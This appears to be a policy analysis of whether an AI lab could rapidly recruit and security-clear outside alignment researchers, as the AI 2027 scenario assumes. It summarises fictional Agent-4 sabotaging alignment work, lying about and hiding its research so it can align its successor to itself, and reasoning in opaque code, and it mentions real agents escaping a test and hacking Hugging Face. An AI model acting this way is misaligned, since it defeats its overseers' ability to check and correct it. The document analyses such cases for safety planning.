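# Expanding an AI lab's alignment team in a crisis: the assumption in AI 2027

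## What AI 2027 assumes about outside alignment researchers

AI alignment is the work of making an AI system's goals and behaviour match what its developers intend, and of checking that they do. Few people work on the hardest part, which concerns systems more capable than any human. A company that discovered in the middle of a race that it needed many more of them would have to bring them in quickly from outside. *AI 2027*, by Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025), describes this in a forecast written as a story. A fictional American company finds signs that its best model is working against it, takes in several dozen outside alignment researchers within weeks, and adds hundreds more about two months later. In that version of events, the company regains control of its AI and humanity survives.

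Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author, left OpenAI in 2024 and runs the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that forecasts the future of AI. For *AI 2027*, he and his four co-authors drew on about 25 tabletop exercises, in which players act out the moves of companies and governments, and on comments from more than 100 people. About a million people visited the story's web page in the first few weeks, according to 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice. Axios' *First look* (2026) reports that Vice President JD Vance has read it.

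Alignment is hard to check because nobody writes an AI model's behaviour line by line. Developers train a large neural network on text and tasks and adjust it according to how it performs. The company in the story also trains its models on the Spec, a written statement of the goals and rules they should follow. Its staff cannot look inside the network and see whether a model has adopted the Spec. A model that passes every test may have absorbed the rules, or it may follow them only while that serves some other goal, or only in situations that resemble its training. In a video on the scenario, 80,000 Hours compared this to a job interview, where every candidate gives a good reason for wanting the job, including those who only want the salary. A model that pursues goals other than the intended ones is misaligned, whether or not this ever shows in its behaviour.

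### The evidence against Agent-4

OpenBrain, the fictional company in AI 2027, stands in for whichever American firm leads, and its main rival, DeepCent, stands in for the best in China. OpenBrain uses each of its models to help build the next, so its research speeds up. In January 2027 it decides to hold back its newest model and limits knowledge of what the model can do to a small group, which Kokotajlo and colleagues call the silo. According to a footnote, the silo contains 200 OpenBrain staff and 50 government officials. Of the 200 staff, 140 work on making the models more capable, ten on alignment, 25 on security, monitoring and control, and 15 on teams that assess dangerous capabilities. The other ten are executives.

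In May, a contract with the Department of Defense requires anyone who works on the models to get a security clearance within two months. Most employees do. The project sidelines or fires some non-Americans, some people with suspect political views, and some AI safety sympathisers, for fear that the sympathisers might become whistleblowers. In October, the project looks for people with similar views on AI safety.

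Agent-4 arrives in September. A single copy is better at AI research than any human, and OpenBrain runs 300,000 copies at about fifty times human thinking speed. Agent-4 is misaligned because its training rewarded success at difficult tasks but rewarded honesty only where the trainers could check it. Two findings cause alarm. First, copies of Agent-4 do better on some alignment tasks when random noise is present in them. Noise should make a model worse, so the improvement suggests that the undisturbed copies had been using part of their ability to sabotage the work. Second, interpretability probes, which read a network's internal activity, detect themes such as deception and AI takeover in copies working on unrelated assignments.

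None of this is proof, because the probes are prone to false alarms and each anomaly alone could be another oddity of a system nobody fully understands. The alignment researchers still write a memo, and the safety team asks the leadership to shelve Agent-4 and have its predecessor, Agent-3, design something less capable and easier to inspect. The leadership hesitates because DeepCent is two months behind and Agent-4 now runs much of the company's daily business, including its cybersecurity.

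In October 2027 a whistleblower passes the memo to the *New York Times*. Congress sends subpoenas, foreign governments protest, and the White House sets up an Oversight Committee of company leaders and officials. The worried researchers ask the committee to stop all internal use of Agent-4. Their opponents answer that the evidence is inconclusive and that a pause would give China the lead. The committee votes 6–4 in both of the story's endings. In one, it votes to carry on, and in 2030 AI systems kill almost everyone. In the other, the slowdown ending, it votes to slow down and reassess.

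Outside alignment researchers appear only in the slowdown ending of AI 2027. In the ending where OpenBrain races on, the silo still has about ten alignment researchers, with many copies of Agent-3 to run their experiments. Kokotajlo and colleagues say these researchers are held back by the need for human judgement. They cannot trust Agent-3 to tell a good solution from one that merely looks good, so the ten of them have to judge every result themselves. The obvious remedy is to add more researchers, as the slowdown ending does.

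### Two intakes in about three months

In AI 2027 (Kokotajlo et al.), Agent-4 keeps running after the vote. OpenBrain first locks the shared memory that half a million copies of Agent-4 had used to exchange information, so the copies must write to one another in English, which people and weaker models can follow. It then "quickly vets several dozen top external alignment researchers" and brings them into the project, "quintupling total expertise, and decreasing groupthink". They are the first intake and arrive during October 2027.

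AI 2027 gives the starting number for the fivefold growth in a footnote. It estimates that, at the time of writing, each leading AI company had between zero and a few dozen people working on aligning superhuman systems, as opposed to present-day chatbots. In the scenario, OpenBrain has about ten people in the silo with at least a year's experience of that work. It has a few more outside the silo, and many more inside who have spent years training less capable systems and attacking them to find faults, but who only recently began working on superhuman systems. Fivefold growth from ten gives fifty, so the first intake is about forty people, which roughly matches "several dozen".

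The multiplication measures expertise by headcount, so it holds only if a newcomer counts for as much on arrival as someone who has worked with OpenBrain's models for a year. It also depends on who is counted in the original team. If the 40 people in the January footnote who do security, monitoring, control and capability assessment are counted alongside the ten alignment researchers, OpenBrain starts with 50, and 40 newcomers would not double the team. There is a reason for the narrower count, since experience with a chatbot may transfer poorly to a system that outthinks its testers. But then the same standard should apply to the newcomers, which makes the pool they come from much smaller.

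AI 2027 covers the second intake in one sentence, which opens the January 2028 chapter. "Over the last month, hundreds of alignment researchers joined the project" puts their arrival around December. AI 2027 doesn't explain who they are, although OpenBrain has by then absorbed much of the staff of its American rivals. If "hundreds" means only two hundred, the alignment team has grown from ten people to about 250 in roughly three months.

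AI 2027 describes the vetting of the several dozen outside researchers with one adverb and doesn't mention any vetting of the hundreds. In May, the government expedites clearances for people already on the payroll, and the deadline is still two months. The outsiders in October have less time. By November, OpenBrain has already "spent October training a less capable model", so vetting and admitting the outsiders, investigating Agent-4 and building its replacement all happen within about one month.

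### What the newcomers do

The enlarged team first tries to reconstruct Agent-4's research on mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to understand a neural network by working out what its internal parts compute. Agent-4 had falsely presented its results as too complicated for humans. The team takes frozen copies of the model from one week ago, two weeks ago and so on, isolates them, and asks each the same questions about that research. The copies can no longer coordinate, but they all fall back on the same simple claim that the techniques are beyond human understanding. The researchers know the field and keep asking about details, on which the copies contradict one another.

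The team then checks Agent-4's earlier statements with a new lie detector, trained on falsehoods that the alignment staff had found in its messages. The team learns that Agent-4 had mostly solved interpretability, that humans could understand its discoveries, and that it was hiding them so that it could align the next model to itself. OpenBrain shuts it down and restarts older models to continue the work. Outside expertise matters most visibly in this part of the slowdown ending, because a questioner who did not know interpretability would have had no follow-up questions to ask.

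The team now has enough people to pursue dozens of research agendas at once, and its members argue hard over the merits of each. Most of the resources go to one agenda, keeping the model's reasoning in English and never training that reasoning to look good. Agent-3 and Agent-4 had reasoned in a dense internal code that humans could not read. The new approach produces Safer-1, which speeds up AI research about 20 times, compared with 70 times for Agent-4. Safer-1 is still misaligned because its training is largely the same, but its overseers can read its reasoning and would notice any serious plotting.

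After the second intake joins, the researchers use Safer-1 to test training methods. They compare the Spec with the model's written reasoning, discard the methods that fail, and repeat. This process produces Safer-2, which is transparent, aligned, and roughly as capable as Agent-4 was in October. Kokotajlo and colleagues credit the outcome partly to the larger number of researchers and partly to the many schools of thought the newcomers bring. They note that AI systems do most of the intellectual work and all of the coding throughout, which makes the humans' contribution hard to isolate.

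DeepCent is a kind of comparison case. It suspects that its own model is misaligned, has even less alignment expertise than OpenBrain had in August, and settles on a strategy that seems sound to everyone in the room. Its next model is thoroughly misaligned. AI 2027 plainly treats the makeup of the room as important, but DeepCent differs from OpenBrain in other ways. It never stops to rebuild its model, and it has a fifth of OpenBrain's computing power. OpenBrain may also have raised the share of computing power it uses for alignment training, from 1% to something like 40% in AI 2027's example. Any of these differences could explain OpenBrain's better result, and the story gives no way to tell which did.

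The outside researchers also have only about six months to make a difference, from the first intake to April 2028. By then OpenBrain has Safer-4, which is far beyond human ability in every field, and the alignment researchers can no longer keep up. AI systems produce most of the safety case, the structured argument that Safer-4 is safe to use. The team is divided and some members ask for more time, but the company goes ahead.

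### What the authors have said since

The slowdown ending is a forecast of how things might go well, and AI 2027 says that it "makes optimistic technical alignment assumptions". It was written after the race ending, which was the best guess at what would happen, and two appendices explain that it is not a recommendation. AI 2027 describes it as muddling through with a combination of luck, hard technical work and the right people winning power struggles.

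Eli Lifland, one of the five authors, went further in *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, an August 2026 episode of the AI safety research podcast AXRP. He said they had tried for some time to write a good ending that would still work if two or three months of slowdown proved too short to solve alignment. They could not come up with one that seemed realistic, because a longer pause needed more cooperation between governments than they could make believable. In the published ending, Lifland said, "we barely got by", and OpenBrain had too little time to test whether its improvements were working.

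AI 2027 gives OpenBrain three months to find and absorb outside researchers, partly because the recruiting had to fit the scenario's short timeline. The timing could still be right, but the needs of the plot are weaker support for it than an estimate of how long such recruiting takes.

In the same interview, Lifland described a very simple model of the odds that alignment succeeds, which he had worked on for a later scenario. Its two inputs are how much computing power goes into alignment, compared with what a company would put into capabilities at full speed, and how good the decisions of the company's leaders and the alignment team's leaders are. The number of alignment researchers is not an input, though extra people might still help if more and better advisers lead to better decisions. This is limited evidence about the value of extra researchers, since Lifland himself doubted that such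 a model would be of much use without a better account of how training shapes an AI's goals.

He also told AXRP that the alignment techniques in the story are meant as a plausible example, and that the authors are not confident that any of them is what would happen. When the story came out, Kokotajlo's median forecast for artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can match top human experts at practically any mental task, was 2028. By the last official update before the interview, it had moved to 2030, though he still gave about a 20% chance that such AI would arrive by the end of 2027.

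In July 2026 the AI Futures Project published its recommendations in *AI 2040: Plan A*. As Rodriguez and Cox summarise it, the United States and China strike a verified deal to prevent runaway AI progress, and superintelligence arrives in 2040 after a cautious decade of work on alignment. Axios adds that the proposal would force more transparency on AI companies and spread power across more firms and countries. *AI 2040: Plan A* is not a retraction, because the project had declined from the start to recommend the slowdown ending. But the gap between a decade and three months suggests how strongly the project would prefer not to depend on recruiting researchers in a crisis.

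Someone may have to depend on one anyway, if the warning comes late and the race is close. For it to work as it does in the story, four claims have to be true:

1. Enough suitable people exist outside the company: about forty top alignment researchers at first, and hundreds more within three months.
2. The company and the government can vet these people and admit them to a secret project in weeks.
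3. The newcomers become useful in weeks, on systems that they have never seen before.
4. Having more humans on the problem changes the result, even when AI systems do most of the research.

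## Counting and recruiting the available researchers

Counting researchers can partly test the first claim, that enough suitable people exist outside the company. Technical AI safety, the wider field that includes alignment, is small enough for one person to count its researchers by reading organisations' websites.

### How large the field is

The most detailed public count of this kind dates from September 2025. Its compiler listed 67 active organisations that do technical AI safety research and estimated that they employed 604 full-time equivalents (FTEs), with two half-time people counting as one FTE. The same person's estimate for 2022 was about 300. Another 500 or so FTEs worked on policy, governance and advocacy in 2025, but OpenBrain needs technical researchers.

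The compiler found the organisations through web searches and Google's AI search tool, Gemini Deep Research, then visited each website. The compiler guessed each organisation's FTEs intuitively, based on its team page, LinkedIn and how much research it had published. For the big companies, the compiler relied mainly on papers and research agendas, and guessed 40 FTEs at Anthropic, 30 at Google DeepMind, 15 at OpenAI and five at Meta. To estimate growth, the compiler assumed that each organisation had always been as large as it was in 2025, added up the FTEs for each year since 2010, and fitted a curve, which rises by 21% a year.

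Most of the objections from readers were that the count was too low. A researcher at the Center for Human-Compatible AI, a university group listed at ten FTEs, thought the group had about 18. The same researcher said the list left out several Chinese institutes, as well as academics who study safety without calling it that. Another reader put Google DeepMind's safety team at more than 40. The compiler largely agreed. The company figures covered only teams working full-time on safety or interpretability, so they left out anyone who splits their time between alignment and ordinary model testing. Smaller errors inflated the count, since some employees of safety organisations do no safety research and one organisation was listed twice.

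The 2022 count put the field at fewer than 50 people in 2016, but the 2025 count raised that figure to more than 100. One reader argued that if each new count finds people whom the last one missed, the 2025 figure is probably 50–100% too low as well. The compiler replied that the newer count included more organisations but also used a different method. The 2022 count assumed that an organisation began with one person and grew steadily, while the 2025 count assumed that it had its full 2025 staff from the year it was founded. That change raises the figures for 2016 without finding anyone new, so the revisions are weaker evidence of an undercount than they look.

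The same change affects the growth rate. Overstating the early years makes growth look slower than it was, and a field that doubled between 2022 and 2025 grew by about 26% a year. If the 2022 count missed many people, though, 26% is too high. Two more years of growth at 21% would take the field from 604 FTEs to about 880 by late 2027, when OpenBrain starts recruiting, and growth at 26% would take it to about 960.

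Events since the count suggest that 880 is not too high. The compiler put the UK government's AI Security Institute, which tests advanced models, at 50 technical FTEs. In 2026 the institute reported more than 100 technical staff, although many of them study cyberattacks and other misuse rather than alignment. In February 2026 it also announced 60 grants for alignment research through its Alignment Project, which had raised £27 million. Some of that money probably went to academics missing from the count.

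Team names are a poor guide to the size of the companies' own alignment efforts. Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team* reports that OpenAI moved the team's seven members to other jobs. The team's purpose was to promote OpenAI's mission of making artificial general intelligence benefit everyone, so disbanding it doesn't imply a loss of alignment researchers.

### Narrowing 880 people to a shortlist

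Only some of the 880 could do what OpenBrain needs in October 2027. The company entries in the count add up to 90 FTEs, which would grow to about 130. OpenBrain already employs some of these people, and its rivals have no reason to lend it the others while they are still racing it. Excluding company staff leaves about 750.

The next requirement is a relevant specialism. By the count's own categories, a little under half of the people outside the companies work on interpretability, evaluations of what models can do, the safety of language models, or control, meaning ways to use a model safely even if it is misaligned. The rest work on theory, security, robustness and other topics, or mainly run training programmes. Taking half of the 750 leaves 375.

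The count doesn't cover the remaining requirements, so the shares here are guesses. OpenBrain counted its own staff as experts if they had at least a year's experience. In a field that grows by 21% a year, about one person in six arrived in the last twelve months, even if nobody leaves. Many of the others have never worked with the internals of a leading model, because the companies keep those private. Suppose half of the researchers have the experience. Some of them live abroad, since Apollo Research and the AI Security Institute are both in London and one of the listed university groups is in Beijing. Suppose two-thirds live in the United States or could move there within weeks, and half of those are willing to join and free to start at once.

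| Stage | People left | Forty recruits as a share | 300 recruits as a share | People left if the true field is twice as large |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole field, late 2027 | 880 | 5% | 34% | 1,760 |
| Outside the AI companies | 750 | 5% | 40% | 1,500 |
| Relevant specialism | 375 | 11% | 80% | 750 |
| A year's work with leading models | 190 | 21% | More than exist | 380 |
| In the US, or able to move quickly | 125 | 32% | More than exist | 250 |
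| Willing and free to start | 60 | 67% | More than exist | 120 |

The first intake of about forty is possible on these numbers, but it would take two-thirds of the people who qualify. AI 2027 describes the recruits as "top" researchers, and a company that hires that large a share cannot be choosing only the top ones. If the field is twice as large as the count suggests, the share falls to a third, which leaves some room for choice.

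OpenBrain could not recruit 300 people in either case. Even with the larger field, it would need four out of every five experienced specialists in the world, including those who live abroad and those who don't want the job.

The result depends heavily on the guesses. If three-quarters of people pass each of the last three tests, about 160 remain. If only a third pass each one, 14 remain, too few even for the first intake. Multiplying the shares treats the tests as unrelated, which probably underestimates the pool, because someone with experience of leading models is more likely than average to live in California already. Even so, no plausible set of shares leaves 300 of the 375 specialists available.

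The pool is even smaller for the first intake's main task, questioning Agent-4 about interpretability. According to the count, there were about 80 interpretability FTEs outside the AI companies in 2025. At the same growth rate, there would be about 120 by late 2027, and forty recruits would be a third of them.

### What would release them

About 510 of the FTEs in the 2025 count worked outside the AI companies. Roughly 130 were in university groups, 50 at the AI Security Institute, and the other 330 at non-profits, start-ups and training programmes. The obstacles to hiring them away differ by type of employer.

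Academics are probably the easiest to borrow, because universities are used to granting leave. Yarin Gal kept his post at Oxford when he became research director of the UK government team that later became the AI Security Institute, and Nitarshan Rajkumar, the team's first researcher, paused his PhD to join. October is an awkward time to leave because teaching has just started, but a university can find a replacement lecturer. It is less clear how many academics would give up publishing for as long as the project stays secret.

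OpenBrain can recruit from non-profits faster if it signs a contract with the organisation and takes the whole team. The 2025 count lists 31 FTEs at METR, a non-profit that tests what AI systems can do on their own, 19 at Apollo Research, which looks for deception in models, and ten at Redwood Research, which works on control. Contracts with all three would cover more than the first intake, with people who already know how to work together. But testing organisations need to be independent of the companies they test, and METR could hardly publish a judgement on OpenBrain's next model if half its staff had helped to build it.

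Government institutes can second staff, lending them while keeping them on the government's payroll. The UK AI Security Institute's *Our fourth progress report* (2024) mentions plans for such exchanges with Canada. An American company would need agreement between the two governments to bring British officials into its most secret project, and in an emergency that agreement could come quickly or too late to help.

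Researchers' willingness to join is harder to estimate than any of this, and some of the best-qualified people have recently been leaving the companies. Josh Engels left Google DeepMind's safety team in August 2026 and joined METR. The Indian Express' *‘We need more time’* (2026) reports that he turned down offers from Anthropic and OpenAI because of how high he thought the stakes were. His colleague Bilal Chughtai also resigned. DNA India's *‘AI can kill us all’* (2026) reports that he called on the companies to slow their race and coordinate, and that in his next job he would help more people work on catastrophic risks.

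Researchers like these might refuse to join OpenBrain in an ordinary month but accept in October 2027, just after its committee votes to slow down. They had asked for more time to do safety work, and a slowdown would give them some. But Agent-4 is still running when OpenBrain sends the invitations, and much of the company's leadership opposed the slowdown. A sceptic could reasonably suspect that OpenBrain wanted well-known names to calm the public. Two people are also a very small sample, and resignations get more press coverage than decisions to stay.

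### The staff of the closed companies

In November 2027 the President closes the advanced AI projects of the five American companies trailing OpenBrain. Kokotajlo and colleagues add in a note that the companies' leaders "and much of their staff" join OpenBrain. These people arrive too late for the first intake but could make up a large part of the second.

The second intake brings a modest number of alignment researchers. If OpenBrain is the company with the largest safety team in the 2025 count, its rivals had about 50 FTEs, which would become about 70 by late 2027, or about 145 if the true numbers are twice as high. Outside the companies, the first intake leaves about 20 qualified people on the smaller estimate and 80 on the larger one. So even if everyone from both groups joins, the second intake comes to about 90 people, or 225 if the field is twice the size, compared with the "hundreds"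 in AI 2027.

OpenBrain could close the gap by moving other researchers into alignment. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a proposed treaty with commentary, puts the number of researchers at the top AI companies on the order of 5,000. If one in twenty switched to alignment, the project would gain 250 people. Unlike most academics, they would know how leading models work. OpenBrain doesn't have enough computing power for everyone's projects, so many might be glad of something useful to do. But very few would have any experience of alignment research, so they would not meet OpenBrain's own standard for experts, which is a year in the field.

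Experienced people are scarce even among the 5,000. The same commentary cites a 2025 interview with David Luan, then head of Amazon's research lab for artificial general intelligence, who said he would trust fewer than 150 people with an enormous amount of computing power to develop a leading model. That is one person's estimate, and he meant people who make models more capable. But a company that wanted both forty top alignment researchers and a full set of the people Luan described would be recruiting from two very small groups.

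A larger pool of machine-learning talent exists outside the AI companies. Schons, Bermejo and colleagues (2026), in *How much technical talent is there?*, looked for it in IT consultancies. They screened 2,121 organisations and found 403 that offered machine-learning services, with about 3.3 million employees in total. They used keyword filters and language models to judge LinkedIn profiles against 585 that two people had rated by hand. Their central estimate was 1,121 people with the skills to do technical machine-learning research, with an 80% interval from 252 to 3,165.

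The range is wide because the method wrongly accepts about seven in every hundred unqualified people, while perhaps one person in 3,000 in the workforce qualifies, so the estimate depends heavily on statistical correction. When Schons and his co-authors applied the method to Anthropic, they found nine machine-learning researchers among 2,000 employees, which is plainly wrong. They attribute the error to assumptions designed for consultancies.

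Their work trial is better evidence that useful people are available. They approached 97 companies, 20 applied, and eight spent three days extending existing research code with a new method for making a model forget specific information. Five of the eight earned at least a conditional recommendation for safety work, and three scored above 90%. The task was real engineering on someone else's research idea, which the firms seemed to prefer. Even the strongest wanted an outside "vision holder", such as a senior alignment researcher, to set the direction and own the results.

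That is the wrong kind of help for OpenBrain, because its AI systems already do all the coding and it lacks senior alignment researchers. When Schons and colleagues gave the same three-day task to AI agents built on GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, every run scored between 30% and 40%. In 2025, that suggested consultants could do work that AI could not. Both models are now more than a year old, and OpenBrain's Agent-3 is far more capable than either.

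### How fast the UK built a team

Counting researchers shows who could be hired, but not how quickly. The closest real case for the speed of hiring is the UK's Frontier AI Taskforce, which the government set up in June 2023 to test advanced AI models. It became the AI Safety Institute that November and the AI Security Institute in February 2025. When the technology investor Ian Hogarth arrived as its chair, the department responsible for it employed only one researcher with frontier AI experience, Rajkumar, who had three years of it.

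The Taskforce measured its progress by adding up its researchers' years of experience with frontier AI. Its first progress report, after 11 weeks, gave a total of more than 50 years (Frontier AI Taskforce, 2023). Some of the recruits had worked at Microsoft or DeepMind, and others came from safety groups such as Redwood Research and the Center for Human-Compatible AI. Seven weeks later, the second report put the total at 150 years (Frontier AI Taskforce, 2023). In February 2024, Hogarth (2024) reported in *AI Safety Institute* that the team had 23 technical researchers with 168 years of experience between them, or a little over seven years each. If the average was the same in 2023, the team had about seven researchers in September and about 20 at the end of October.

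| Date | Time since the start | Technical researchers | Combined years of experience |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2023 | Start | 1 | 3 |
| 7 September 2023 | 11 weeks | About 7 (estimate) | More than 50 |
| 30 October 2023 | 18 weeks | About 20 (estimate) | 150 |
| 5 February 2024 | Almost 8 months | 23 | 168 |
| May 2024 | Nearly a year | More than 30 | Not given |
| June 2026 | Three years | More than 100 technical staff | Not given |

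At its fastest, the Taskforce hired nearly two researchers a week. OpenBrain has to hire ten a week to get forty by the end of October, and the UK team took about a year to reach close to that size.

The comparison is unfair to OpenBrain in some ways. The Frontier AI Taskforce had to build its reputation while hiring. It said its hardest challenge was persuading leading researchers to join, and it admitted it could not compete on pay. The Institute now adds a "technical talent allowance" to civil-service salaries, and most of its offers fall between £65,000 and £145,000. OpenBrain can pay far more. It also has the world's most advanced model to study, and by October 2027 researchers in the field know from the newspaper why it needs help.

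Other differences made hiring easier for the Taskforce. It could advertise in public and describe the work to anyone who asked, and today the Institute can hire people of almost any nationality for technical posts. The Taskforce also had a deadline that people could plan around, the international summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park in November 2023. The team added 100 years of combined experience in the seven weeks before the summit and 18 in the three months after it, a period Hogarth says it used to consolidate.

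The most senior people took longest. When Hogarth's team began hiring in July 2023, one potential recruit doubted that they would ever get someone like Geoffrey Irving, who then led a safety team at Google DeepMind. Irving joined in February 2024, seven months later. Leading researchers usually have a team and projects to hand over, so they may not start until months after accepting an offer. OpenBrain's recruits would have to leave those projects unfinished.

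Some early recruits didn't stay long. David Krueger, a Cambridge academic who helped set up the Taskforce, returned to his university work after six months. Rumman Chowdhury, announced as a research director in October 2023, had stepped back from the role by February. Neither departure did obvious damage, and six months would have been enough for OpenBrain, because the outside researchers in AI 2027 have only about that long to make a difference. Others, such as Jade Leung, stayed much longer. She came from OpenAI in October 2023 and became chief technology officer, and the UK government made her vice-chair in September 2026, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026).

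The Taskforce also gained capacity without hiring anyone. By September 2023 it had agreements with ARC Evals (the group that became METR), Redwood Research and the security firm Trail of Bits, among others. Two founders of the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit that works on how the public can shape AI, joined on secondment. The number of partner organisations grew to 11 by the end of October and to more than 20 by February 2024. Such agreements are the best argument that adding forty people in a month is possible, because a single negotiation can bring in a whole team without the separate negotiation, tests and interviews that the Institute still requires for each hire. A list of people and teams drawn up in advance would shorten the process further.

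### What it would cost outside oversight

OpenBrain would most want to recruit people who check AI companies from outside. METR, Apollo Research and the AI Security Institute together had about 100 technical FTEs in the 2025 count, and would have roughly 145 by late 2027 at the field's growth rate. If the first intake came entirely from these three, they would lose more than a quarter of their technical staff in one month, probably the most experienced people.

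Demand for their work was already growing in 2026. METR and Redwood Research analysed more than 1,300 transcripts to work out how OpenAI's agents had broken out of a test and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In September, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed giving independent auditors the same access to leading models as employees. Every company that accepted such a plan would need auditors who understand its models about as well as its own safety team does, and those auditors would come from the same few hundred people.

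In the slowdown ending, recruitment would draw outside experts into the project just after the news about Agent-4 breaks, when the public most needs independent experts it can trust. If the leading ones join, its secrecy rules would bind them, and the people left to judge the project's claims from outside would know less about the subject. By April 2028, when the alignment team is divided over whether Safer-4 is safe to use, nobody outside has both the expertise and the information to settle the argument.

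The case for recruiting them anyway is that outside experts can't see much without access. METR could investigate the Hugging Face attack because it had the transcripts. From November 2027, OpenBrain is the only American company building the most advanced systems, so an evaluator who stays outside has nothing comparable left to evaluate. An expert inside the silo who can read Agent-4's messages can do more for everyone's safety than the same expert outside, relying on a newspaper article.

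Most of the conflict disappears if the experts work inside OpenBrain without changing employer. An evaluator who is paid by METR and can report to METR or Congress adds to OpenBrain's expertise and can still contradict its leadership. OpenBrain's secrecy rules would have to allow those reports. In AI 2027, the alignment team's memo reached the public only because someone leaked it.

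## Vetting newcomers and obtaining security clearance

Anyone who agrees to help OpenBrain, whether as an employee or as an evaluator employed by another organisation, must still be vetted before entering the silo. AI 2027 says only that the company "quickly vets" the first intake. That could mean any of three checks, which take very different amounts of time.

Competence is the quickest thing to check. The field has several hundred people, and OpenBrain's alignment staff have read the candidates' papers and worked with some of them, so a few phone calls may be enough. A company background check confirms a person's identity, past jobs and criminal record, and usually takes days. For a security clearance, the government investigates a person's background and then decides whether they may see classified information. OpenBrain can request a clearance but cannot grant one.

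The scenario requires newcomers to have a security clearance. The government wrote that rule into OpenBrain's contract in May, and nothing in the October chapter suggests that the government has dropped it. The government has also just increased its control over the company through the Oversight Committee.

Government officials judge clearance applicants against 13 written guidelines, which cover matters such as foreign influence, debt, drug use and allegiance to the United States, but not worry about AI. A clearance doesn't guarantee entry, because whoever controls the information must also agree that the person needs it. In May, the project used that discretion to push out AI safety sympathisers as likely whistleblowers. Someone later leaked the alignment team's memo, so the officials who wanted those people gone may feel vindicated. The committee can reverse the policy with a single vote,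 but granting clearances takes longer.

### How a Top Secret clearance works

Nobody can apply for a clearance on their own. A federal agency or a company with a classified contract has to sponsor the person and explain why the job requires it. OpenBrain can sponsor its own hires, but METR could not sponsor its staff unless the government had first cleared METR itself to handle classified work. The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA), which carries out most of the government's background investigations, aims to finish that vetting within 14 days for 90% of companies, according to one of its planning documents. Each employee's clearance takes additional time.

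The applicant then fills in a long questionnaire about the past decade or so, covering addresses, jobs, foreign travel, relatives and contacts abroad, drug use and debts. This stage, known as initiation, also includes submitting fingerprints and getting the package accepted. It takes 20 days on average for contractors' staff, according to ClearanceJobs, a recruitment site for people with clearances that also reports on the process. In early 2026 the government's investigators sent back 3.4% of cases for correction, which took 12.5 days on average, according to the *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report* (2026) from the Performance Accountability Council, the interagency body in charge of reforming the system.

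The investigation takes 97 days. Investigators check records and interview the applicant and people who have known them as colleagues, neighbours or friends. In the last stage, adjudication, other officials read the file and decide whether the person is an acceptable risk. This takes 126 days.

Most of those 126 days are probably spent waiting. In March 2026 a DCSA adviser told an advisory committee on industrial security that the agency had worked through pending investigations so quickly that cases had piled up at the next stage. ISOO's *National Industrial Security Program Policy Advisory Committee (NISPPAC) Meeting Minutes* (2026) record a backlog of 3,000 cases at the Top Secret level and 9,000 at the Secret level.

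The three stages add up to 243 days. If OpenBrain's recruits had submitted their forms on 1 October 2027, the average applicant would have received a clearance around 31 May 2028. By then, OpenBrain has released a smaller version of Safer-4 to the public. Access to the most sensitive intelligence can take longer. The Institute for Law & AI's *Building AI Surge Capacity* (2025), a study of how the government could bring in outside experts during an AI crisis, estimates that a Top Secret clearance with that access takes six months to over a year.

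According to the minutes, 98% of applications and reinvestigations end favourably. The process therefore seems to delay applicants more than it screens them out, although people who expect to fail may never apply, and companies may not sponsor them.

### Which figures can be compared

The figure of 243 days comes from a public meeting of the same advisory committee. ClearanceJobs attributes it to Tom Giancoli of DCSA, and *Contractors Seek DCSA Metrics on Continuous Vetting* (Jamison, 2026) dates his presentation to 2 September 2026. One account of the presentation gives 984,000 contractor employees under continuous monitoring and the other gives 948,000, so somebody swapped two digits. The clearance times appear free of such errors, because the stages add up to the stated total for both Top Secret and Secret.

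Official publications give much lower numbers, mostly because they count different cases.

| Average time | Part of the process | Whose cases | Cases included | Period |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 243 days | All of it | Contractors | All | Reported September 2026 |
| 227 days | All of it | Contractors | Fastest 90% | October–December 2025 |
| 205 days | All of it | Whole executive branch | Fastest 90% | October–December 2025 |
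| 97 days | Investigation | Contractors | All | Reported September 2026 |
| 60 days | Investigation | Everyone DCSA investigates | Fastest 90% | April–June 2026 |

The 227 days come from ClearanceJobs' *How Long Does It Take to Get a Clearance* (2026), and the 205 days from the Performance Accountability Council's *TW 2.0 Quarterly Progress Review (FY26-Q2)* (2026). The council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report Supplemental Metrics* (2026), which covers the following quarter, reports the 60 days, down from 157.

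Congress introduced the "fastest 90%" measure in 2004. It leaves the slowest tenth of cases out of the average, which can make a large difference if a few cases are very slow. Suppose that nine investigations take 60 days each and a tenth takes 430. The same investigations average 60 days by the fastest 90% measure and 97 days when all ten are counted. The 430 days are only an illustration, since the real 60- and 97-day averages also cover different groups of people. But the example shows why subtracting 227 from 243 doesn't establish that clearances have slowed by 16 days. The council is moving to an average of all cases so that agency leaders can see the outliers.

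The slowest tenth of clearance cases matters more to OpenBrain than to most employers. Cases tend to take longer when investigators have to follow up relatives abroad, years of study in another country or past drug use. These are common among AI researchers, so the average time across all defence contractors may be too optimistic for them.

The quality of the data is also in doubt. In 2024 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that officials lacked reliable figures on how often agencies accept one another's clearances. More recently, according to ExecutiveGov, it found that agencies were missing their targets in nearly every phase of the process. The Performance Accountability Council says it can't fully audit the figures for provisional approvals because it has to collect them from each agency by hand. In one recent quarter, only about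 half of the agencies responded.

These averages don't measure how fast the government could clear forty people if it tried. DCSA had more than 152,000 cases open in mid-2026, so putting forty more at the front of the queue would barely add to its workload. In AI 2027, the government had already rushed most of OpenBrain's own staff through clearance. The interviews would still take time, but an order from the White House could remove nearly all of the waiting.

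### Legal shortcuts

Several rules let people start work before the full clearance process ends or without going through it again. Executive Order 12968, which President Clinton signed in 1995, contains most of them. The operating manual for defence contractors and later directives from the Director of National Intelligence add details.

| Route | Who grants it | Speed | What it doesn't cover |
|---|---|---|---|
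| Temporary eligibility, or interim clearance | Security officials authorised by the head of an agency | Weeks in simple cases | Non-citizens; any information outside the categories named in the approval |
| One-time access to a higher level | The same officials | No fixed time, since there is no new investigation | Anyone without a completed clearance; anything not on a written list; anything after 180 days |
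| Recognition of an existing clearance | The agency that receives the person | Five business days by rule; about two within the Department of War, as the Department of Defense is now called | Interim clearances; people whom nobody has cleared |
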